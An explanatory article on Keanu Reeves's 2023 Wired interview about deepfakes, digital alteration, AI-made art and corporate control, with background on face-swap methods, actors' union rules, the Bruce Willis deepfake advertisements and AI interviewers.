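# Keanu Reeves's 2023 Wired interview on deepfakes, AI art and loss of agency

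## The interview and its background

In February 2023 the magazine Wired published an interview with the Canadian actor Keanu Reeves about films, artificial intelligence (AI) and the companies behind it. Reeves was promoting *John Wick: Chapter 4*, an action film due in cinemas on 24 March. The best-known passage concerns deepfakes, which are video, images or sound in which AI gives someone a face, body, voice, actions or words that were not theirs. Reeves called deepfakes "scary" because a performer loses "agency", by which he meant a say in what the performance expresses.

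The Wired journalist Angela Watercutter interviewed Reeves, then 58, and Chad Stahelski, the film's director. Her article, "Keanu Will Never Surrender to the Machines", was the cover story of the magazine's March issue. It went online on Tuesday 14 February, according to PetaPixel's *Keanu Reeves's Film Contract Bans AI and Deepfake Technology* (2023). The two men paused the interview to pose for the magazine's photographs.

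Press accounts disagree about who brought up AI. Landymore's *Keanu Reeves Worried AI Could Soon Replace the Journalists Who Interview Him* reports that Reeves asked Watercutter whether a bot might one day do her job, while The FPS Review's *Keanu Reeves Comments on the Use of AI and Deepfakes* reports that she asked him. Watercutter clearly raised the subject of deepfakes. The Allard School of Law's *Keanu Reeves Contracts Ban Digital Editing and Thoughts on Deepfakes* reproduces her two questions, one about a clause in Reeves's contracts and one about a Russian advertisement with a deepfaked Bruce Willis. Reeves's most famous remarks were therefore unprepared answers to her questions.

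Stahelski had been Reeves's stuntman on *The Matrix* and went on to work on further films with its makers, the Wachowskis. In Mathai's *Chad Stahelski Considers The John Wick Films 'Children Of The Matrix'*, he describes those years as a decade of film school. Arguing for real stunts, he told Wired, "You can't beat the blood, sweat, and tears of real people." According to Lainey Gossip, audiences swung back towards practical stunts as computer effects became seamless during the 2010s, and the *John Wick* films benefited from the shift. Reeves praised the cinema screen for its scale and for the intimacy of a face twenty feet tall. Both men were selling a film whose appeal is real people performing difficult stunts, so their commercial interest matched their taste.

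### Reeves and technology before 2023

Reeves was an obvious person to ask about technology because of his earlier roles. In *Johnny Mnemonic* (1995) he played a courier who carries data in a brain implant. In *The Matrix* (1999) and its sequels he played Neo, a hacker who discovers that his world is a simulation run by machines. He also provided the voice and likeness for a dead rock musician whose mind survives as software in the video game *Cyberpunk 2077* (2020). However, according to The A.V. Club's *Keanu Reeves has a lot to say on AI, deepfakes, VFX*, he is less interested in science fiction as a genre than in "the storytelling of humans and their interactions with technologies".

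Other people wrote those roles, so *Side by Side* (2012) is better evidence of what Reeves himself thought. This documentary, which Chris Kenneally directed and Reeves co-produced and narrated, follows the industry's move from photochemical film to digital cameras and projectors. Reeves got the idea at a New York laboratory while working on *Henry's Crime* (2010), which he starred in and produced. Technicians there had to match a film print to its digital version, a step they called "side by side". Reeves told Salon (2012) that he felt he was watching the end of film.

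Deutsch reports in *The End of Film?* that Reeves and Kenneally spoke to more than 140 people over about a year and a half, just under 70 of whom appear on screen. The interviewees included George Lucas, Martin Scorsese, David Lynch and Christopher Nolan. Reeves was the lead interviewer, and Kenneally took over when Reeves was away acting. The two men told the Los Angeles Times, in *Berlin Film Festival*, that they did not intend the documentary to take sides.

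Reeves did start with a leaning, though. He told Campbell (2012), in *Keanu Reeves on 'Side by Side' and the Future of Film*, that he had asked what cinema was losing while Kenneally asked what it was gaining, and that by the end he thought he had shifted further than Kenneally. He then shot *Man of Tai Chi*, the first film he directed, digitally. This history suggests that he doesn't dislike new tools on principle.

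Reeves had already raised several of his later worries in 2012. He told Campbell of Nolan's complaint that artists were losing the choice of working on film, and said that producers were comparing film at a dollar a foot with digital at eighty-three cents. In a line from the documentary quoted on IMDb's *Side by Side* page, he speaks of "presenting a complete unreality" and making viewers feel that it is real. He told Deutsch that Scorsese thought audiences no longer believed the image, and that James Cameron had asked when it had ever been real. Speaking to Salon, he wondered whether digital viewing forces people into a "permanent present", and then asked, "who does that benefit?" The directors and cinematographers of *Side by Side* feared for their materials and their craft, whereas in the 2023 Wired interview Reeves was worried about the actor's own face.

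He also had some dealings with the businesses he criticised. SlashFilm's *Why Keanu Reeves Will Never Let Himself Be Deepfaked Into Movies* notes that he advised the Futureverse Foundation, a metaverse initiative. The metaverse is a shared virtual world that users enter through screens or headsets, and technology companies promoted it heavily in 2021 and 2022. Kotaku's *Keanu Reeves Continues To Have The Best Tech Takes* recalls that Reeves scoffed at Facebook's metaverse and at NFTs, which are tokens that record ownership of a digital item, in an earlier interview with The Verge. He was promoting a technical demonstration based on *The Matrix* at the time, and Warner Bros. sold *Matrix* avatars as NFTs for $50 each before the fourth film's release.

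### Hollywood in February 2023

When the interview appeared, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT was eleven weeks old. The image generators Stable Diffusion and DALL-E 2 had opened to the public in the second half of 2022. All three are generative AI, software that produces text, images, music or video after training on existing examples. 80 Level's report on Reeves's remarks noted that the film director Guillermo del Toro had already called AI art "an insult to life itself".

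*How A.I. is reshaping the way movies are made* (Kell, 2023), published the same day as the interview, described AI in film as mostly a means of making actors look younger. Rob Bredow of the effects company Industrial Light & Magic told Kell that his firm was working on more than 30 productions and that he thought all of them used machine learning in some way. He stressed that the final illusion still took hundreds or even thousands of hours of artists' labour. Screenwriters, meanwhile, were alarmed that ChatGPT might take their jobs.

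Actors had begun to organise before this became front-page news. In 2022 Equity, the British actors' union, launched a campaign called Stop AI Stealing the Show. Equity is still campaigning. Bryant (2026) reported in *Cate Blanchett, Ian McKellen, Kate Winslet and More Urge UK Government* in late November that more than 6,000 people had signed an open letter asking the British government to crack down on deepfakes.

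### How a face-swap deepfake was made

Most celebrity deepfakes of the period were face swaps. The Belgian visual effects artist Chris Ume made three good ones of "Tom Cruise", which drew more than 11 million views on TikTok in 2021. He explained the work involved to Kahn (2021), in *Deepfake master behind those viral Tom Cruise videos*. Ume used a free program, DeepFaceLab. *DeepFaceLab* (Petrov, Gao and colleagues, 2020), a paper he co-wrote, explains how the program works.

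Ume started by collecting 13,000 images of Cruise from almost every angle, then another 5,000 to 6,000 for fine-tuning. The software finds the face in each picture, marks its landmarks, and rotates and scales it to a standard position. It can also mask out hands or glasses that cover part of the face. Footage of the stand-in, whose face will be replaced with Cruise's, is prepared the same way.

The next step is training. In the program's simpler design, a neural network called an encoder, E, compresses a picture of either person into a short set of numbers. Each person also has a separate decoder, C for Cruise and S for the stand-in, which is a network that rebuilds a face from those numbers. Training adjusts all three networks until C(E(x)) closely resembles x for every picture x of Cruise, and S(E(y)) closely resembles y for every picture y of the stand-in. It doesn't require pictures of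 the two men making the same expression. Because both people share one encoder, its numbers come to describe what any face can do, such as smile or turn away, and the decoder supplies the identity. To make the swap, the program encodes a frame y of the stand-in and rebuilds it with Cruise's decoder. The result, C(E(y)), is Cruise's face with the stand-in's expression.

Kahn describes the technique as a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes fakes and another is trained to detect them. Petrov and colleagues treat this adversarial training as an optional refinement to the encoder and decoders.

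Ume took about two months to train the model. The stand-in was Miles Fisher, an actor who already looked like Cruise and could imitate his voice and mannerisms. Ume said the videos would have been impossible without him. A few moments in the videos show Fisher's own face, unaltered.

In the last stage the software puts each generated face back in the frame, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result. This took Ume two or three days for each clip, and he spent another 24 hours correcting frames by hand, because the eyes might not align or the hair might change from one frame to the next. "Normal consumers cannot do what I did," he told Kahn. A rough swap took far less time. For one comparison Petrov and colleagues limited training to about three hours on a single graphics card, though the faces measured only 96 by 96 pixels.

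Making a convincing likeness of someone now takes very little source material. *VFace* (2026) presents a method for swapping a face into video with minimal reference data and no retraining, and *From Short Clips to Real-Time Streams* (2026) extends face swapping towards live video. Siwei Lyu (2026), a deepfake researcher at the University at Buffalo, writes that a few seconds of audio are enough to clone a voice convincingly, including its pauses and breathing. He adds that current video models no longer produce the warping around the eyes and jawline that used to reveal fakes.

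### Alteration, replica and deepfake

Reporters often use "deepfake" for any computer work on an actor's face, which makes it unclear what Reeves was objecting to. A digital alteration changes a performance the actor gave. For example, in the film *Here*, the company Metaphysic laid a younger, AI-generated version of Tom Hanks's face over his live acting.

A digital replica is a computer-made version of a performer that can appear in scenes the performer never played. A studio could, for example, scan an actor this year and put the replica into a battle scene next year without the actor on set. The martial artist Jet Li saw a related danger two decades before the interview. He turned down a part in the *Matrix* sequels because the studio wanted to record his moves and, as Kotaku quotes him, "could own (my moves) as an intellectual property forever".

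A TikTok account called "unreal_keanu" posted deepfakes that put Reeves's face on someone else in odd domestic scenes, such as slicing a baguette with a katana. Poynter (2022), the American journalism institute, found that the account had fooled thousands of people even though its profile said "parody".

Which word applies depends on whose performance is under the face and whether the person shown agreed. The software alone does not determine it, since Metaphysic is also known for a deepfake of Tom Cruise. The terms also overlap in use. The 2026 Equity letter, as quoted in Global News' *Cate Blanchett, Kate Winslet and more sign open letter against AI deepfakes*, refers to "unauthorised and malicious" digital replicas, while the headlines use "deepfakes".

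### What Reeves claimed

As The A.V. Club and LaPierre (2023), in *Keanu Reeves Is Scared of Deepfakes*, quote the interview, Reeves made these claims:

- His contracts bar digital alteration of his performances without his consent, and someone once added a tear to his face by computer.
- Actors know that a film will be edited and take part in that process, but a deepfake has none of their point of view, so they lose their agency.
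- Technology is entering education, medicine, politics, war and work, and there is now a great deal of data on how people behave.
- A "corporatocracy" wants to control AI-made music and art.
- The people who pay artists would rather not pay them, and are looking for a way around them.
- Software that writes scripts combines influences, as artists do, but the intention behind the result is an open question.
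- Society will have to face the value, or "nonvalue", of the real, and a 15-year-old had already asked him who cares.
- The metaverse is "a system of control and manipulation".
- Watercutter should worry about a bot doing her job "next month".

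## Deepfakes, the added tear and the loss of agency

Reeves's objection to deepfakes began with his own experience. When Watercutter asked about the contract clause, he told her that someone had added a tear to one of his film performances in the early 2000s, or possibly the 1990s. "It was like, I don't even have to be here," he said in the exchange, which the Allard School of Law reproduces.

An actor who takes a film role accepts that an editor will choose between takes and cut some of the work. Actors also expect small repairs, and Reeves said he didn't mind if someone removed a blink. The added tear bothered him because it changed what his character seemed to feel, apparently without anyone asking him. With a deepfake, the actor gives no performance at all, and Reeves said the result has "none of your points of view".

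Shedding a tear is a decision about the character, while a blink is usually an accident. An actor may have held the tear back on purpose, to show someone controlling their grief. Removing a blink and adding a tear may take a technician about the same effort, so Reeves was not distinguishing them by the amount of computer work.

Ordinary editing can change a performance just as much. The Soviet filmmaker Lev Kuleshov cut the same shot of an actor's face together with a bowl of soup, a coffin and a woman, and viewers are said to have seen hunger, sorrow and desire. That actor had no more say over the sorrow than Reeves had over the tear. Reeves's reply to Watercutter suggests that cutting is different because actors know about it in advance. But if expecting a change makes it acceptable, added tears will become acceptable as soon as they are routine. His argument is stronger if it rests on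 where the expression comes from. Kuleshov used only real footage of his actor's face, whereas the tear added to Reeves's face was one he never cried.

### What is known about the clause

Reeves would not name the film and was unsure of the decade. He also did not give the clause's wording or date. He described it only by answering "Yeah, digitally" when Watercutter said that "years ago" he had stopped anyone from manipulating his performances without his "say-so".

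The Independent's *Keanu Reeves reveals unusual CGI clause in his contracts* presents the tear as the reason Reeves added the clause, and places the question about the clause after the story. In the Allard School's version, the question comes first, and Reeves never says that the tear led to the clause. The natural reading is still that it did, since he offered the tear as his explanation.

"Say-so" suggests that the clause requires Reeves's consent, so a studio could presumably still alter his face if he agreed. Without the wording, nobody outside the negotiations can tell whether the clause also covers trailers, video games or a digital replica. If it dates from the early 2000s, its drafters cannot have had deepfakes in mind.

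### Bruce Willis and MegaFon

Watercutter then asked about Bruce Willis "getting deepfaked into Russian telecom commercials". Her phrasing suggests that Willis had no part in it, but the facts are less clear.

The advertisements were for MegaFon, a Russian telephone company, and appeared in 2021. A company called Deepcake made the deepfake. According to Freethink's *Bruce Willis sells his likeness for a deepfake ad*, the company trained its software for 14 days on 34,000 images of Willis in his thirties and early forties. The software then put his face on a body double, Konstantin Solovyov, who did the acting, much as Miles Fisher did in the Tom Cruise videos.

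In September 2022 the Daily Mail and the Telegraph reported that Willis had sold Deepcake the rights to his face. The BBC's *Bruce Willis denies selling rights to his face* quotes his agent as saying that Willis had "no partnership or agreement" with the company. Deepcake also denied the reported sale, saying that the rights were his by default, but maintained that Willis "gave us his consent (and a lot of materials)" for his digital twin. The BBC asked the agent whether Willis had ever worked with Deepcake, and whether a quotation on its website praising the "precision" of his character was accurate. The agent had not answered when the BBC published the article.

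Fortune's *Bruce Willis denies selling the rights to his face* ran the agent's statement under a subheading saying that Willis denied giving his consent, but the agent denied only a partnership or agreement with one company. Willis could have agreed to the campaign with MegaFon or an advertising agency, in which case both statements would be true. Freethink reports an estimated fee of $1–2 million, which would fit some kind of deal. The published statements don't settle whether he consented.

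If Willis did consent, he decided whether his face would appear, for which product and at what price. That is substantial control, and someone whose face a stranger has copied has none of it. But agency in Reeves's sense is a say in what the performance expresses. Solovyov and the director made those choices, so Willis's position would have been close to that of someone who licenses a photograph.

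Willis may have done more than sign. Freethink attributes a statement to him saying that even from another continent he could "communicate, work, and participate in the filming". If he approved the script and asked for changes, he had a say similar to a producer's and could have vetoed an unwanted tear. Consent with that much involvement restores part of an actor's agency, but not the small choices of timing and expression that an actor makes while playing a scene.

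In March 2022 Willis's family announced that he would step away from acting because of aphasia, a disorder that affects language. A replica may be the only way for an actor in that position to keep appearing and earning, which is why Freethink presents the advertisements as a good use of the technology. But it also reports that Deepcake would need only three to five days to recreate Willis for any project his estate approved, in which case Willis himself would neither perform nor decide whether to take part.

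### Reeves's own digital doubles

Reeves had worked with a digital version of himself fourteen months before the Wired interview. *The Matrix Awakens*, released in December 2021, demonstrated Unreal Engine 5, a set of tools for building video games. Reeves and Carrie-Anne Moss, his co-star in the films, appear in it as highly realistic digital people. According to Hypebeast's *Keanu Reeves and Carrie-Anne Moss Discuss Making 'The Matrix Awakens'*, the two actors found this "interesting" and "trippy". Reeves joked that they could stay at home and let their avatars do the work.

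In the other case, Reeves had not given permission. A modder called Catmino made a modification for *Cyberpunk 2077* that let players put his character, Johnny Silverhand, into the game's sex scenes. CD Projekt Red, the studio behind the game, had it removed. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Cyberpunk 2077 devs say no to sexytime with Keanu* quotes the studio's rule that players may largely do as they like with invented characters, but must not put models of real people in potentially offensive situations without "their explicit permission". The article also raises the possibility that Reeves might laugh about it.

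An interviewer from The Verge told Reeves about the mod in December 2021, and he seemed not to have heard of it. "It's always nice when it's nice," he said, as The A.V. Club reports. He then imagined a business in which "you could not even have to be there" and people could have sex with your avatar, which horrified Moss.

That line is almost the same as his complaint about the tear. In 2021 he was amused that his body could be used without him, and in 2023 he told Watercutter that he had been bewildered to be unnecessary.

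Judging by these two cases, Reeves probably objects to edits that viewers would mistake for his own acting. Everyone who saw the tear would have thought he had chosen to cry, but nobody who installed the mod thought he had chosen to act in those scenes. He doesn't object to the technology itself, since he willingly took part in *The Matrix Awakens*. Missing consent doesn't fully explain his objection either, because he had not agreed to the mod and laughed anyway.

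The evidence for this reading is thin. Reeves was joking in a promotional interview, and The A.V. Club thought he was partly trying to horrify Moss. He may also have changed his mind by 2023. Still, the reading fits what he later did about people who impersonated him.

### People the clause does not bind

Reeves's clause can stop a studio that hires him from adding a tear, but it has no effect on a stranger with a face-swapping program, because a contract binds only the parties who sign it. The TikTok deepfake account "unreal_keanu" had reached 438 million views when Thalen wrote about it in *Don't fall for this Keanu Reeves deepfake on TikTok*.

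In July 2025 Malay Mail, citing The Hollywood Reporter, reported that Reeves was paying thousands of dollars a month to Loti AI, a Seattle company that finds fake accounts strangers run in his name and asks platforms to remove them. Its founder, Luke Arrigoni, said it had issued nearly 40,000 takedown requests for Reeves in a year. Platforms typically remove the accounts within 48 hours, which can be long enough for a scammer to find a victim. Someone using the account "Keanu_Reeves68667" tried to sell an undercover reporter a $600 fan club membership while Reeves was at a film premiere.

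The figure of 40,000 counts Loti's requests about impersonation in general, not just deepfakes. Most of the fake pictures in the report were edited copies of a single photograph of Reeves at a motorcycle event in Italy in 2017, and a scammer can do a good deal of harm with an old photograph and chat messages.

Reeves spoke about the problem on the American television programme Today in October 2025. Press reports collected in OECD's *Keanu Reeves Targeted by Harmful AI Deepfakes and Scams* confirm the date. He was asked about an AI-made picture announcing his marriage to his partner, Alexandra Grant, which he first saw when a member of the programme's staff showed it to him. "It's not a lot of fun," he said, according to 80 Level's *Keanu Reeves Shares His Thoughts about His Deepfakes*. He then acted out a phone call in which he answered "No!" to someone asking whether he was really selling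 a product.

By then the complaint was rather different from the one about the tear, because a fake endorsement involves no performance to spoil. It makes the public believe that Reeves recommends something, and his fans can lose money by trusting him.

### The American union's rules

Most actors can't negotiate a clause like Reeves's, so they rely on the agreement between the American performers' union, SAG-AFTRA, and the major studios. SAG-AFTRA's *2023 Memorandum of Agreement* (2023) sets out the union's first detailed rules on replicas and digital alteration in film and television, which it won after a months-long strike in 2023.

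A producer must get a performer's consent before digitally altering a recorded performance, and the request must include a "reasonably specific description" of the change. Consent is not needed if the material "remains substantially as scripted, performed and/or recorded". Changes for cosmetics, timing, continuity, visual effects and "other similar purposes" are also exempt.

Removing a blink from Reeves's performance clearly counts as a continuity or cosmetic edit, so the producer does not need to ask him, and he would not mind.

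The added tear is a harder case. If the script had no crying in it and Reeves did not cry, the tear departs from both the script and the performance, and the producer should need consent, though the producer could still call the tear a visual effect. If the script called for tears and Reeves chose to play the scene dry-eyed, the words "and/or" give the producer a better argument because the altered scene would match the script, even though this is the case in which the actor has most clearly expressed a point of view.

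The 2023 wording also let a producer change the script after filming and then alter the performance to match. The successor agreement, which runs from July 2026 to June 2030, closes this gap. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script that the performer received by the last day of performing the scene. A producer can therefore no longer justify adding the tear by writing it into the script afterwards. The producer and the actor could still dispute a tear that was in the script from the start but that the actor decided against.

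Under the 2023 rules, an arbitrator can award only money to an actor who wins such a dispute, and cannot order the studio to remove the tear.

The rules on replicas are stricter. The 2023 agreement applies them where a replica gives "the clear impression" that the performer did the work when the performer did not, which is close to the worry about attribution. A producer must get consent to use an actor's replica in a different film and negotiate payment for that use separately. The producer generally cannot get this consent when first hiring the actor, except for planned series such as trilogies. The agreement also covers a producer who types an actor's name into an image generator to give an invented character that actor's recognisable eyes or mouth. Satire, biography and other uses that the American constitution protects as free speech need no consent.

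The 2026 agreement extends the protection to replicas that a studio builds from a film's ordinary footage, without scanning the actor. For films that start shooting from July 2027, a studio will also need consent to use a replica to dub a performance into another language. During a strike, producers may not use replicas in place of performers who could refuse to work. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Reveals Details of 4-Year Agreement With Studios, Including Merged Pension Plan* reports that producers must also have an "articulable business reason" for asking to scan someone, though according to the agents' summary they need not volunteer it. Members approved the deal with 91.4% in favour, according to Screen Daily.

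Consent protects an actor less when they need the job. In *A.I. Consent* (2024), a bulletin for members, SAG-AFTRA asked whether a producer could refuse to hire someone who declined a replica, and answered, "The short answer is yes." The union defended the rule by arguing that performers would at least know about the replica before accepting the work. Reeves can turn down a film over a clause, and a studio that wants him will probably give way, but a day player who refuses a scan may lose the part.

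### The British open letter

Union agreements, like Reeves's clause, bind only producers who have signed them. The signatories of Equity's November 2026 open letter to the British Culture Secretary, Lisa Nandy, want broader protection through "personality rights", which would let people object to unauthorised AI replicas of themselves. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), these rights would cover appearance, voice, mannerisms and movement, and would belong to politicians and the general public as well as performers. Euronews' *Judi Dench and Cate Blanchett among actors urging UK government* (2026) also lists Judi Dench among the signatories.

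The signatories overstate the problem when they write that there are currently "no protections in place." English courts already allow some claims over false endorsement, and the singer Rihanna won one against the clothing chain Topshop over a T-shirt bearing her picture. But such a claim depends on showing that buyers were misled, and English law has no general right to control one's own likeness. An actor whose replica appears in an invented scene, with nothing for sale, may have little legal protection.

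Bryant quotes the union's three reasons for acting now: to protect the arts, reduce online abuse and defend democracy. Only the first resembles what Reeves told Wired, though the second is closer to what he described on Today. A personality right would apply to strangers who had never signed a contract with Reeves, but he would still have to find them, so he would probably keep paying Loti.

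## AI-made art, the companies behind it and "Who cares if it's real?"

Reeves also thought that AI threatened other people's work, including that of his interviewer, Watercutter. She was not worried that a bot would take over her interviews in her lifetime. According to Landymore, Reeves looked her "dead in the eye" and told her to worry about it happening "next month".

The subject came up again during the photo shoot. Watercutter saw a tweet from a writer whose client had stopped paying for work that an AI bot would do for free. She told Reeves about it and joked that he was probably right about the bots. He didn't laugh, and said of corporations, "They don't give a fuck." When she mentioned that Wired's staff had unionised, The FPS Review quotes him as replying, "That's cool. See how long that lasts." He added that his fingers were crossed. His own union won its first detailed rules on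 AI later that year, so he may have been too pessimistic about unions.

### Bots as interviewers

Software did produce a notorious interview within weeks, but it supplied the celebrity's answers. In April 2023 the German magazine *Die Aktuelle* put "Michael Schumacher: The first interview!" on its cover. Schumacher, a former Formula One champion, has lived in seclusion since a brain injury in 2013, and the interview came from an AI website. The magazine disclosed this in the article, but the cover only hinted at it with the line "It sounds deceptively real." DW's *German editor fired over AI-created Schumacher 'interview'* (2023) reports that the publisher apologised and dismissed the editor, and that the family said it would take legal action.

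Reeves's warning about interviewers took until 2025 to find a close match, the podcast *Virtually Parkinson*. Its host was an AI version of Michael Parkinson, a British chat-show presenter who had died in 2023. Its makers drew on more than 2,000 of his interviews. The AI host held unscripted conversations with real guests, starting with the singer Jason Derulo. Podcasting Today's *Talk show podcast with AI version of Michael Parkinson* found the result a little too perfect and lacking Parkinson's "soul". The series ran to 11 episodes, and Play Podcasts, a podcast directory, lists no new episodes for over a year.

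Researchers have used AI interviewers more than broadcasters have. Anthropic (2025), the company behind the chatbot Claude, describes a tool that interviewed 1,250 professionals for 10 to 15 minutes each. Staff helped plan the interviews and analyse the transcripts, but the software held the conversations and adapted its questions to the answers. In December 2025 the company used an AI interviewer with a much larger group. The Next Web's *The largest AI survey ever reveals what humans actually want* reports a total of 80,508 people in seven days, across 159 countries and 70 languages. Nobody would have hired enough people to do that many interviews in a week, so the software took hardly any work away from human interviewers.

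A case in April 2026 was closer to Watercutter's own field, journalism. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, received an email from "Michael Chen", supposedly a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus. According to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026), the email gave the title of an article that Chen had supposedly not yet written and offered only a written interview with loaded questions. Calvin passed it to Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project, which investigates AI companies. Johnston found that AI had probably written the email and almost everything on the site. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* reports that the site had nearly 100 articles, which contained real quotations that the fake reporters had gathered.

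Wired has had its own trouble with invented journalists. In 2025 it removed an AI-written article, and *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the magazine caught a supposed freelancer called Margaux Blanchard because the payment details did not match the name.

Reeves's prediction was therefore roughly two years early, though much closer than Watercutter's. So far, people have mostly used the software for questionnaires and research interviews. Magazines still send people to interview film stars in person, and part of that job is noticing how the star reacts, including when they don't laugh.

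### Why buyers go around artists

Reeves gave buyers two motives for going around artists: the cost, and the trouble of dealing with people who are "tricky" and "messy".

Anthropic's interviews include examples of the first. A creative director said that a product photographer who used to charge $2,000 a day was "now not getting my business". A voice actor said that some parts of the trade, such as industrial voice work, had "essentially died". These are individual reports from a group of 125 creative workers the company found through online job platforms, so they show that such losses happen but not how common they are. The creative director, who admitted that "my gain is another creative's loss", also complicates the idea of corporations against artists, because in this case one creative worker had stopped hiring another.

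Esquire Singapore provided an example of the second motive in March 2026. Mackenyu, an actor in Netflix's *One Piece*, had posed for its cover but not answered its emailed questions. The staff fed his old interviews into the AI tools Claude and Copilot and published the answers they generated. Esquire did this to get around his silence, and probably not to save a fee, since magazines don't normally pay actors for promotional interviews.

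The invented Mackenyu said he wanted to make his late father, the action star Sonny Chiba, proud. Lee (2026) reports in *High-profile gaffes surrounding AI use offer cautionary tale* that Esquire later removed the comments about his father. Reeves had objected to a technician giving his character an emotion he had not played, whereas Esquire's software attributed a private emotion to Mackenyu himself.

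### ChatGPT, Nirvana and intention

Reeves was kinder about the software. When Watercutter said that ChatGPT could write scripts by combining other ideas, he called this "cool", because artists also synthesise their influences. He then asked what "the intention behind that synthesis" was. In LaPierre's account, this came after his remark about pay, so he may have been thinking of whoever orders the script as well as the program that writes it.

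Reeves mentioned songs "made by AI in the style of Nirvana", the American rock band whose singer, Kurt Cobain, died in 1994. He didn't name a song, but the most likely candidate is "Drowned in the Sun", which its makers labelled "In the style of Nirvana". The Toronto mental health organisation Over the Bridge released it in 2021 as part of a set of songs imitating musicians who died at 27.

An earlier candidate is "Smother", by the YouTuber Funk Turkey, which Dawson (2020) covered in *Listen to a fake Nirvana song created using artificial intelligence*. Software helped with the words, but according to Ultimate Classic Rock, everything except the percussion was recorded live. Reeves's phrase "made by AI" suits "Drowned in the Sun" better.

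Even so, people did much of the work on it, according to Rolling Stone Australia. The team took 20 to 30 Nirvana songs as MIDI files, which store a piece's notes as digital code. They split the songs into hooks, solos, vocal melodies and rhythm guitar parts because the program, Google's Magenta, handled whole songs poorly. Magenta produced about five minutes of new riffs at a time. O'Connor, who led the work, called 90% of the output "really bad and unlistenable", and his staff listened through it for the good moments.

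Another program generated lyrics from a few opening words, and the staff searched "pages and pages" of results for lines that fitted the tune. An audio company arranged the parts. Eric Hogan, who fronts a Nirvana tribute band, sang the song after someone on the team hummed it for him. He also offered to play the guitar, but the producers preferred the machine-generated part. The whole set of songs took about a year to develop and six months to record.

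The intention behind this synthesis came from the people involved. They wanted musicians with depression to know that help exists, and they shaped the song largely by choosing what to keep.

Hogan heard a clear message in the lyrics, about being a weirdo and liking it, and thought they were more direct than Cobain's own. A listener can evidently find meaning in words that nobody sat down to write, which weakens Reeves's objection. But the staff had picked those lines out of many pages, so some of the meaning may be theirs. Reeves's question is harder to answer for the finished songs, vocals included, that a user can now get from a one-line request, because they involve far less of this selection.

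### The corporatocracy

Reeves found the products charming ("Look what the cute machines can make!") but warned that a "corporatocracy", or rule by corporations, wanted to control them. The worry is commodification, in which art becomes mainly something for a company to own and sell. People enjoy the novelty and get used to it, and then the companies that own the tools decide what everyone sees and hears. "What's going to be pushed on us?" he asked.

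"Drowned in the Sun" is a weak example of this. Over the Bridge had no plans to sell the song, and although the song relied on a Google program, Google did not choose its message.

The site that sent "Michael Chen" is a better example. It published attacks on critics of the AI industry. Johnston concluded in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* that the site appeared to have received money from a super PAC (an American campaign group that can raise unlimited funds) linked to OpenAI. If Johnston is right, people with a stake in AI were deciding what readers saw while hiding behind invented reporters.

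Film studios already choose which scripts to make and how heavily to advertise them, and Reeves was on a studio's publicity tour when he gave the interview, so one could reply that corporations already control art. But he also said of artists, "We push back, we have our own ideas." A studio that needs actors and writers has to listen to some of their objections. If it can do without them, it saves their wages and hears fewer objections. This connects his complaint about pay to his complaint about control, and it is the strongest part of his case.

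### Two versions of the teenager

Reeves illustrated changing attitudes by telling Watercutter about explaining *The Matrix* to a 15-year-old. When he said that his character was fighting for what was real, the teenager answered, "Who cares if it's real?" Reeves went straight on to talk about AI music, the corporatocracy and the "value of real, or the nonvalue".

Reeves had told the story more cheerfully in a December 2021 interview with The Verge, which BroBible's *Keanu Reeves Talks About The Metaverse And Cryptocurrency* reproduces at length. He was having dinner at the house of a director whose children were about 13, 15 and 17. None of them had seen the film, so their father asked Reeves to describe it. He explained that a man in a virtual world discovers a real one and badly wants to know which is which. A girl asked, "Why?" Reeves asked if she really didn't care whether it was real,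 and she said she didn't. "It's awesome," he told The Verge.

The later version leaves out the dinner, the other two children and Reeves's delight. He may have shortened it because Watercutter asked him about deepfakes, whereas The Verge had asked about virtual worlds. Generative AI had also improved a good deal in the fourteen months between the interviews.

However, the change of heart is smaller than it looks. In the 2021 interview, his co-star Moss said the thought of a virtual world for her children made her want to cry. When Reeves began to tell her that she would still be able to sit around a table and talk, she asked what would happen if she could not tell whether the table was real. He agreed that this was a question people were "confronted by very quickly". In 2023 he again said that people would be "confronted" by the value of the real. Between the two interviews, an interviewer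 from the website Uproxx reminded him of the story, and he summed it up as "value of reality" (reprinted in Kosmal, 2022, in *Celebrity Q&A*). Reeves seems to have both liked the girl's answer and worried about it.

### The cave wall

Reeves called the metaverse a "sensorium", meaning an environment that takes over the senses, and "a system of control and manipulation". According to The A.V. Club, he then compared its users to people kneeling before a cave wall, watching projections, with no chance to look behind them "or to the side".

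The cave comes from Plato's *Republic*. Prisoners have been chained facing a wall since childhood. People carry objects between the prisoners and a fire behind them, casting shadows on the wall. The prisoners have never seen anything else, so they take the shadows for the whole of reality. One prisoner gets free and struggles to accept the sunlit world he sees. When he returns, the others think the journey has ruined his eyesight.

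Plato was mainly interested in ignorance and education and says little about the people carrying the objects, but Reeves was more interested in them. His users cannot turn around to see who is in control. Similarly, in 2021 he objected less to virtual worlds than to the company that wanted to build one, asking, "Can we just not have metaverse be invented by Facebook?"

The cave image is an exaggerated description of the metaverse. Users put the headset on themselves and can take it off, and most people never bought one. A cinema is arguably more like the cave, since the audience sits in the dark facing a wall while a projector runs behind them. But the audience knows about the projector and can learn from the credits who made the film.

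### The case for not caring

The teenager's position was reasonable. People cry over characters in novels and make close friends online, and the tears and friendships are real. If a song consoles someone, that consolation is just as real when a program wrote the tune. On this view, an experience can matter whatever produced it, and Reeves's character was wrong to think his life inside the simulation had been worthless.

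Philosophers have argued for decades over whether it matters if an experience is real. In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. He expected most of them to refuse it, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they had. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed the case by asking students to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine and could leave. When he told them nothing about the life outside, roughly half chose to stay. Some of the reluctance Nozick expected may therefore be attachment to the life people already have, real or not.

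Landymore compares the teenage girl at dinner to Cypher, the character in *The Matrix* who betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life back in the simulation. The comparison is unfair because she didn't ask to forget anything. Cypher asks the machines to wipe his memory, so he cares enough about the truth to want to forget it.

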